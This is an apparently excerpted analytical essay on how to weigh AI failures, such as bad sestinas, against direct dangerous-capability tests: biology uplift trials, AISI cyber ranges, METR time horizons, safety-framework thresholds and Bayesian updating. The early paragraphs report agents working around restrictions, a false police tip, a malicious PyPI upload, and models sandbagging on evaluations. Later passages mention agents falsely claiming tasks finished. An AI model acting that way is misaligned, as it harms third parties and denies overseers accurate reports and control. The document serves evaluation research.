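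The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in their records, marked as spam, and no investigator had received it. The same sentence in a chat window would have been an ordinary, visible error. Haiku 4.5 needed only access to a web form, not unusual capability, to submit it as false information in a murder inquiry.

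A single false tip is far from severe harm, but agents carry out many tasks. If agents did something like this once in 100,000 tasks, a company running ten million tasks a day would have 100 such cases daily. The false tip was also unusual among the October cases. Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task, so they came more from pushing to finish the task than from ignorance.

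In a September assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Both were present in the case that worried the company most, in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Claude's false beliefs only made the spies of 2025 spend a few minutes checking its work. They were more serious in the PyPI case, because a model that had judged its situation correctly might have stopped.

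## Testing for dangerous capability directly

Poems and invented citations are at best indirect evidence about how dangerous a language model is. Testers now have better evidence about several dangers because they can give a system a practice network to attack, or give beginners a laboratory and a chatbot, and record what happens.

### What makes a test informative

A test bears on danger only if its tasks use the skills that the harm requires. The testers also need to work hard to get the system's best performance, since an attacker would. Experts have to attempt the same tasks, because a score of 40% means little until we know whether they get 20% or 90%. The tasks should be new, or at least unpublished, so that the system can't have learned the answers in training. The testers should also write down in advance which scores would count as close to danger and which as far from it. Otherwise,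 people can explain away a score they didn't expect, by calling a poor one a near miss or by deciding that a good one came from an easy test.

It also matters how hard the test is compared with causing the harm. If the test is easier, so that any system able to cause the harm would pass, a failure is reassuring, but a system that passes may still be unable to cause it. If the test is harder, a pass is alarming and a failure is little evidence either way. Writing a sestina is neither kind of test, because we have no reason to think that a system able to take over a network could write one, or that a system able to write one could take over a network.

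### Questions that virologists find hard

The cheapest tests are sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question usually comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the system must pick out every true one. With six statements, a random guess succeeds one time in 64. Experts who take the test for comparison get 15 to 30 minutes per question and can use anything except a language model or a colleague. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first published results, from 2025, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities.

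How models compare with experts depends a good deal on the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model beat the human average of 40% on 350 unpublished virology questions. On 108 questions about finding the mistake in a published laboratory procedure, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI had changed the laboratory questions from multiple choice to short written answers, which makes them harder and more realistic.

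By 2026, an expert-level score on the virology test no longer distinguished the most worrying models from others. In May, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open model built for programming scored roughly as well as human experts, but no better than other open models. Failing the test would still be informative, because a model that can't tell why an experiment went wrong is unlikely to help a beginner fix one.

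Zhang and colleagues tested whether a person can use this knowledge. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With the models, they also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models alone often did better than the people using them, so the novices presumably didn't make full use of the models' help. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

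Only ten of the 57 participants took the written and multiple-choice tests, so those results depend on very few people. Nobody had to use any equipment either.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether such gains carry over to a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

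The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled part of the process of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome, which was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

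| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and people with strong forecasting records | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Too few people finished the trial for us to conclude that AI doesn't help novices. The ratio of the two success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

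The other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range lies just below the one Zhang and colleagues found for work at a computer. The two ratios measure different things, but the comparison supports the suspicion that knowledge tests overstate how much AI helps in practice.

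Hallucination was part of the reason. In one task the participants had to choose the right materials, and the models often gave wrong answers. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner but was no more likely to request the right materials. This is good evidence that a failure ordinary chatbot users know well can obstruct dangerous work when the user is a beginner who can't spot the error. There were other obstacles. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

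The result applies to beginners using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. A trained biologist might benefit much more, or might need less help. On the other hand, the trial supplied a working laboratory and didn't require participants to obtain materials, so a real project would be harder.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a series of them to test whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish without human help. Its first large range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. An attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

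In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of steps is the more useful figure, because a result from so few attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

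| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

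A model that fails partway through a cyber range, at step 16 for example, might get further if the testers let it use more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power that AISI let them use improved their performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off.

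The Last Ones is easier than most real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. A model that fails the test with a generous budget is therefore unlikely to succeed against a well-defended company. For the same reason, AISI said that Mythos Preview's success showed only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks.

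AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Its network resembles that of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its completed runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out a true success rate below about 78% on this network, at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78).

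This is alarming in a way that the April result wasn't, because many real networks are probably less secure than Zero Energy. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure isn't very reassuring, since a model can fail on AISI's hardest network and still take over an easier one.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions should be less useful to a criminal. That protection may not last long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones. AISI measured a smaller gap in 2026 but cautioned that open models might not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly.

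Active defenders can make AI attacks much less successful. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took over every machine on an undefended network. Adding an AI defender cut the attacker's success rate to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) reported that leading systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but were far from reliable over a whole attack. Their results varied widely from run to run, they missed less obvious openings, and they left warning signs when defences were active. Both studies came before GPT-6, so current models would probably succeed more often, but a defender may well still help.

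### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Whether a system could act harmfully on its own depends partly on how long it can keep working toward a goal. METR, whose data Ord used for his half-life argument, measures this with the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which may be several times longer than the AI takes.

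METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the time that professionals took when they succeeded. The 50% horizon is where the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. With a standard logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of task length,

odds of success = (*T*/*t*)^*b*,

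where *t* is the length of the task, *T* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *T*/4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Its 99% horizon would be only about 7 minutes, though METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

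Which horizon matters depends on the danger. For a criminal who can try many targets and easily recognise a success, a 50% success rate is more than enough. A system trying to carry out a long project unnoticed needs to succeed at more than half its tasks, so the 80% horizon is more relevant, though it may still be too lenient. An agent also tends to get the same result each time it attempts a given task, so an attacker could concentrate on the kind of task it always gets right. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks near that length.

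Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026 responds to the 12-hour estimate. The essay advises against taking that estimate literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them.

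The test has since become too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR enlarged its set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost all of it. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, and the last update in its log is from May. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, METR found that AI's software-engineering ability had been doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If horizons had grown at that rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the best models would now be at nearly 60 hours, which the present tasks can't confirm or refute.

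A short time horizon would be good evidence that a system couldn't run a long project alone, so it was reasonable to be reassured when the best models' horizons were only minutes. A long horizon is weaker evidence of danger, because METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear goals that a program can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Taking over an institution would also involve dealing with people who notice and object, which none of these tasks tests.

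### AI doing AI research

If AI systems can speed up AI research, every other estimate of the time until models become dangerous may be too long. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, describes how some observers expect AI to fully automate the research, causing a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to understand or control, while others regard AI as one more software tool.

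Researchers can give models sample research tasks, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI has taken over in practice. A company can also measure whether its own progress has sped up. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that the research process as a whole had not accelerated significantly, though AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved.

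On 29 November The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. This sounds like a contradiction, but it may not be one. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

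1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes up a fifth of the work and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole process then runs 1.22 times as fast, and even instant coding couldn't raise that above 1.25. A manager might reasonably call such a gain a major factor, while someone looking for a break in a noisy trend could easily miss it. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the phrase loosely in an interview about the company's products.

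METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation, the search for more efficient ways to do a computation. This puzzled METR, because researchers had announced in January that a simple AI method improved on the best known result for all five problems they tried. Companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, in which case the public record would understate the change.

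AI progress did not accelerate in the period measured, which is decent evidence that AI wasn't yet driving its own development. Acceleration would be a late warning, though, because it becomes visible only after it has happened.

### From results to thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks are supposed to connect test results with action. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises each as defining levels of capability that trigger stronger security and stricter controls on release. The company describes how a harm might come about, identifies the capabilities a model would need to make it possible, and chooses tests that would reveal them. Somebody then has to judge whether the results show that the model has reached one of the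 defined levels.

That judgement can be hard because companies usually write the thresholds in words, and a small change of wording can matter. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks, compares versions of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. Version 3.0 covers one that "has been used" to do so. Under version 3.0, a model that could speed up research doesn't cross the threshold until someone uses it that way. The October finding of no significant acceleration would be enough to show that the model was below the version 3.0 threshold, but under version 2.0 the company would also have had to show that the model couldn't cause such acceleration.

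Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for automating AI research. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report* explains that acceleration and automation would probably arrive together, but that either alone could increase some of the risks.

Companies' results are hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) points out that companies' frameworks share the idea of thresholds but test for them quite differently. It also cites a review in which no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. The EU's AI Act avoids testing at this stage by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This rule is easy to apply but doesn't measure what the model can do.

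### When a failure is reassuring

A company that wants to release a model can argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing it, or that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried. The second kind of case is called an argument from inability. It is a respectable version of the argument from visible failures, and it needs premises that the bad poem doesn't supply:

1. The harm is a specific one, caused by a specific kind of person or system.
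2. Every realistic way of causing it requires a certain ability, which those involved can't get from anywhere else.
3. Any system with that ability would pass a certain test.
4. This system failed the test although the testers did everything they reasonably could to help it, and it wasn't failing on purpose.
5. Nothing likely to happen before the next test, such as further training or better tools, would change the result.

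The second premise is difficult because attackers look for ways around obstacles. A team that hires one expert, for example, may no longer need the model to have the missing skill. The third premise is the reason to prefer tests that are somewhat easier than causing the real harm.

The fourth fails if the model recognises that it is being tested and holds back. Google DeepMind's October report has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A chatbot has little reason to write bad poetry on purpose, but a model that had learned that high scores on hacking tests lead to restrictions might have a reason to underperform on them. Testers can make their tests more realistic, look for signs of suspicion in the model's reasoning, or train the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps,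 though none of these is conclusive. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test, as when Claude overlooked signs that it was on the real internet.

The fifth premise goes out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, but a newer version of the same model then solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version's rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good versions would show a rise at least that large about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck. AISI noted that a significant jump in capability can happen without a new release. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy would have been a poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do by September, when GPT-6 Astra appeared.

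Public results lag further behind the models companies have. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and METR says its published time horizons aren't a complete record of the most capable models. A failure by the best public model therefore doesn't show that every existing model would fail. An argument from inability works best for one model and has to be made again for its successor.

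### A test to replace the sestina

The six words that end the lines of a sestina's first stanza constrain every later line. A system that keeps getting them wrong may be unable to keep to early commitments in a long task, so there is some sense in the argument that AI can't be a serious danger because it can't write a sestina. A better test would look for the same weakness in work that could cause harm.

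A direct test has to be for a specific danger. For example, a criminal with no hacking experience might tell an AI system to take over the network of an ordinary medium-sized company, and the system might succeed while the company's staff defend the network. To test for this, security specialists could build 30 new networks based on what they find in real companies and keep them unpublished. Each would have human defenders and the usual security software, and an attempt would end when the defenders shut the attacker out. The AI system would have its normal memory and tools, a large budget and no safeguards. A separate team would spend a month improving the system's set-up on practice networks. Professional security testers would also attack the same 30 networks, with a week for each.

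A pilot should confirm that the professionals can take over a good share of the networks, because Hong and colleagues discovered only during their trial that the tasks were too hard for almost everyone. To test the idea behind the sestina, the designers could make two versions of each network with the same obstacles: a short version in which the system needs each piece of information soon after finding it, and a long version in which it needs some pieces only much later.

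The system would get ten attempts at each version. Attempts on one network tend to succeed or fail together, so the testers should count networks instead of attempts. If the system never succeeded on any of the 30 networks, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it would take over fewer than about 10% of similar networks in ten attempts each (1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095). A success rate near that limit might still be enough for a criminal with a hundred targets, so a sceptic would need more evidence than repeated failure. The testers would publish the following table before they began.

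| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| No networks taken over, attempts stall at an early stage, and ten times the computing power makes little difference | The system is far from this danger |
| The system takes over at least half as many networks as the professionals do | The system is close to this danger |
| Anything in between | Neither side, so repeat the test on the next model |
| Far more successes on the short versions than on the long ones | The suspicion behind the sestina was right about a real weakness, even if the system is dangerous on short attacks |
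| Similar success on both versions | Difficulty with sestinas doesn't carry over to this kind of attack |

Testers could then use the same networks to measure how much the system adds to what a person can do alone. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a suitable format, a trial for AISI in which 157 people of differing skill attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI and half without.

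After Zero Energy, it would be surprising if the leading models failed completely. But in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI defender cut an attacker's success rate from 100% to 55% or less, so a result in the middle row is quite possible.

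## Calculating how much one failure should change an estimate

Failing a direct test and writing a bad sestina can both be evidence that a system is far from a dangerous capability, but they should change our estimates by very different amounts. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of each change. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43, because we expect the hypothesis to be true in three cases for every seven in which it is false. The rule is

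odds after the observation = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of the hypothesis, a ratio above 1 raises them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. A bad poem is therefore evidence that a system is far from dangerous capability only if systems far from it write bad poems more often than systems close to it do.

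People often think about only one of the two probabilities. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a reading for an MIT course, describes a crime scene where two people left blood. One had type O, like 60% of the population, and the other had type AB, like 1%. A suspect, Oliver, has type O. If he was there, the other person must have had type AB, which has a probability of 0.01. If he wasn't, two strangers left the blood, and the probability that one had type O and the other type AB is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.83, so the blood is weak evidence that Oliver was *not* there, even though some of it matches his type.

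### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system is near a specific capability, such as taking over a company's network while its staff defend it. "Near" might mean that the developer could get the system there within a year. The system then writes a bad sestina. If systems near the capability do this 60% of the time and systems far from it do this 80% of the time, the failure multiplies the odds that the system is near by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The odds fall from 0.43 to 0.32, which is a probability of 0.32/1.32, or about 24%.

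Suppose the system instead fails a well-designed direct test. If systems close to dangerous capability fail this test 10% of the time and systems far from it fail 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.11, and the estimate falls from 30% to about 4.5%.

| Observation | Probability if near | Probability if far | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sestina | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 24% |
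| Bad sestina, if every far system writes one | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Bad sestina, if near systems seldom write one | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Failed direct test | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 4.5% |
| Failed direct test, if more far systems pass by luck | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 7% |
| Failed direct test, after poor elicitation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 16% |

The strength of a piece of evidence depends only on the ratio between its probability if a hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives the example of a medical test that detects 90% of sick patients and gives false alarms for 30% of healthy ones. A positive result from it is exactly as strong as one from a test with rates of 60% and 20%, because both results are three times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one.

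The answer in the table depends most on how often near systems fail. If they write bad sestinas 60% of the time, a bad sestina can't lower the estimate below about 20%, even if every far system fails. Anyone who thinks the poem is decisive has to argue that a system near the capability would hardly ever write a bad one, which requires some connection between writing sestinas and taking over networks. A near system might also fail the direct test because the testers gave it poor tools or because it was underperforming on purpose. If that happens 40% of the time, the failure is much less reassuring.

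Bayes' rule doesn't supply the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 10% drops to about 8% after the sestina, and someone who starts at 60% drops to 53%. After the failed direct test, they are at 1% and 14%. They still disagree, but both now think the capability is probably far off.

For hallucination, the ratio depends heavily on which danger we are considering. Suppose an agent, during a set of long tasks, reports some work as finished when it isn't. A system able to run a month-long project alone would seldom do this, so we might guess a 20% chance of it for near systems and 70% for far ones. The estimate then falls from 30% to 11%. If the danger is that the system helps professional hackers, we might guess 60% and 70%, because professionals can check its claims, as the spies who used Claude did in 2025. The same false report then lowers the estimate only from 30% to 27%.

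### Ten bad poems with one cause

Someone who collects ten bad sestinas from one chatbot might multiply ten ratios of 0.75 together. That gives a combined ratio of 0.056 and an estimate of about 2%, which would make the poems seem like stronger evidence than the failed direct test.

As Orloff and Bloom explain, multiplying the ratios is valid only if the observations are conditionally independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the system was near or far, one poem wouldn't help us predict the next. Ten poems from one system usually break this condition, because they can all be bad for the same reason.

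Suppose that half of near systems and three-quarters of far ones have trouble keeping a sestina's end-words in order. Systems with this trouble always write bad sestinas, and the others write them 20% of the time. The probability of one bad sestina is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 for a near system and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 for a far one, as before. Ten bad sestinas in a row make it almost certain that the system has the trouble, so the probability of all ten is about 0.5 for a near system and 0.75 for a far one. The ratio is 0.67, which gives an estimate of 22%. The first poem lowered the estimate from 30% to 24%, and the other nine lower it by only two more points, because extra poems can confirm a weakness but can't make it more relevant to danger.

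Asking ten different chatbots helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was φ = 0.391. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

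*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

For the nine models, this gives 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. If bad sestinas from ten chatbots had the same correlation, they would count as about 2.2 poems, and the estimate would be about 18%. This is a rough guide, since the correlation for verse might be quite different and the formula wasn't designed for likelihood ratios.

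*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, so a second leading chatbot's failure may be especially weak confirmation of the first's. But shared mistakes don't necessarily prevent misuse. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. Someone with a way to check answers could try every model and keep the answer that worked.

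### Failures chosen for sharing

The question of whether to walk or drive 50 metres to a car wash became famous in February 2026, after a user of the social network Mastodon posted that four chatbots had recommended walking. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the post reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and drew 943 comments.

Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* then checked how common the failure was. Only 11 models answered correctly on the first run, and only five of those were right in all ten repeats. The weakness was therefore widespread, but nobody could have known that from the post alone. GPT-5 was right in seven runs out of ten, so an honest user could have posted a screenshot of it succeeding or failing.

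This kind of selection can make a failure almost useless as evidence. Suppose a near system gets some question wrong in 1% of attempts and a far system in 20%. One wrong answer in a single planned attempt has a ratio of 0.05 and lowers the estimate from 30% to 2%. But if a thousand people try the question, and anyone who sees a failure posts it, the chance of at least one post is 99.996% for the near system (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) and practically 100% for the far one, so the ratio is about 1 and the estimate stays at 30%. To learn anything from the post, we need to know how many people tried.

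Researchers also select failures, and good researchers say so. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions with a hidden impossibility, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. They tested drafts on a strong model, rewrote those where it noticed the impossibility, and kept those where it failed. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the trap in 44.5% of the final set and GPT-5.4 in 41.2%. They explain that they designed the test to expose weaknesses, and that it doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

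The same two models did much better on questions that researchers had not selected for causing failures. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) settled on 100 everyday scenarios, each with a hidden requirement, before showing them to any model. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the requirement in every scenario, and GPT-5.4 did so 92% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because these questions offered two labelled options, whereas the trap questions required the model to object to the whole task.

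### Kaj Sotala's argument

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a post by Kaj Sotala from the spring of 2025, makes a more careful argument from failures than most. Sotala collected mistakes that seemed surprising given what else the models could do. In one test, six named tiles sat on a three-by-three grid with three gaps, and the models had to find the fewest moves to a target arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves and lost track of tiles, but repeatedly wrote that it had checked its work. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum. The correct answer is 15, which is the total if every tile moves only towards its target.

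When Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable method, and when given the actual puzzle next, it wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. Models also ignored an instruction to ask one question at a time, and in a story Claude had a character touch an item in the pocket of a jacket she had left in a closet. Sotala concluded that models apply familiar templates without really looking at the problem. The post treats these failures as strong evidence that language models won't reach AGI without a breakthrough, but adds that later success on the same tasks would be "zero evidence" that they could. That October, another forum post, *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current ai progress models*, cited the failures as a sign of a distinct ability that people have and models lack.

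The pair of claims seems to break a rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, sets out in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before a test, the average of the estimates we might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal our present estimate:

P(near) = P(near | failure) × P(failure) + P(near | success) × P(success).

If failure would lower the estimate, success must raise it. In the sestina example, the chance of a bad poem is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 74%. A bad poem lowers the estimate to 24% and a good one raises it to 46%, so the average, weighted by the chance of each result, is the original 30%. Someone who is reassured by a bad sestina but doesn't raise their estimate after a good one isn't using the poem as a test.

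A failure can lower the estimate by more than a success raises it, which helps Sotala's argument. A surprising failure is one that we didn't expect from any capable system. Suppose that systems close to dangerous capability fail the tile puzzle 2% of the time, and systems far from it fail 20% of the time. If we start with a 30% probability that a system is close, a failure lowers it to 4%, while a success raises it only to 34%. Failure can therefore be strong evidence even when success is very weak evidence, but success must still raise the estimate slightly.

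The best defence of "zero" is that publishing a failure changes what the test measures. Sotala expected AI companies to read about the failures and perhaps fix them. If a developer trains a model on the tile puzzle, the model will probably solve it whether or not it can handle unfamiliar problems, so the ratio is 1. If there is a 90% chance that the model was trained on the puzzle, a later success raises the estimate from 30% to 30.4%.

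Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, provide good evidence for this defence. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model hadn't seen. It didn't rise on a related test, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing there. Developers can also contaminate a test by accident. In Olmo 3's training data, the researchers found equivalents of 76% of the problems in a set from the programming site Codeforces. The standard filters together removed only 11% of the matching pairs the researchers had confirmed.

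But this defence doesn't apply to every success. Readers who tried the tile puzzle reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini-high all solved it, o1 and o3 by writing a search program. OpenAI released o1 the year before Sotala's post, so training on the post can't explain its answer. By Yudkowsky's rule, that success should have changed the estimate, if only a little. Sotala agreed that any method that gives the right answer counts. Sotala had put the probability that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture at about 70%, but lowered it to 30% at most after a discussion about teaching models to check their own work.

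One commenter warned that an unusually large number of past predictions about language models' limits had failed, and gave Marcus's as an example. Sotala replied that the prediction in the post was that models would learn to solve the tile puzzle but still show puzzling deficiencies in other important tasks they hadn't been trained on, not that they would never solve the puzzle. Sotala added that people had also overestimated models, announcing with each new one that it no longer relied on templates.

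This reply makes the argument consistent, but if enough people look for puzzling deficiencies, somebody will find one in almost any system, whether it is close to dangerous capability or far from it. The prediction becomes a useful test only if it includes how many such failures we should expect on tasks chosen in advance.

### What fresh examples would settle

A fair test of Sotala's view would use many kinds of simple task that nobody has published, so that training on famous examples couldn't explain the results. The people writing the tasks wouldn't try them on a model first, and ordinary people would do them under the same conditions as the models. Both sides would write down the scores they expected beforehand. Sotala's estimate of the chance that AGI is near would have to rise if new models did about as well as people, and fall if they often failed at tasks that most people found easy.

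Testers need new types of problem as well as old puzzles with the numbers or names changed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason to solve the next problem, while the second may only have to recognize a familiar pattern.

Fresh examples of the same type can show whether a failure is part of a pattern, as they did for the car wash question. In the scenarios that Li and colleagues prepared, ten models available in July 2026 usually noticed the hidden requirement. They did worse when something had to be physically present, as the car does at a car wash, and respected the requirement only 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other types. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models chose to drive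 only 46% of the time on average. The viral failure was therefore part of a real pattern, although Claude Opus 4.6 made none of these mistakes.

Even a clear result in Sotala's favour would be evidence only about general intelligence. A commenter pointed out that an AI could reason badly in unfamiliar fields and still be superhuman in those it was trained for. Sotala accepted that this could happen with persuasion, cybersecurity or bioweapons. Sotala doubted that such a system could take over the world, but thought its failure might also destroy humanity.

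### Overreading successes

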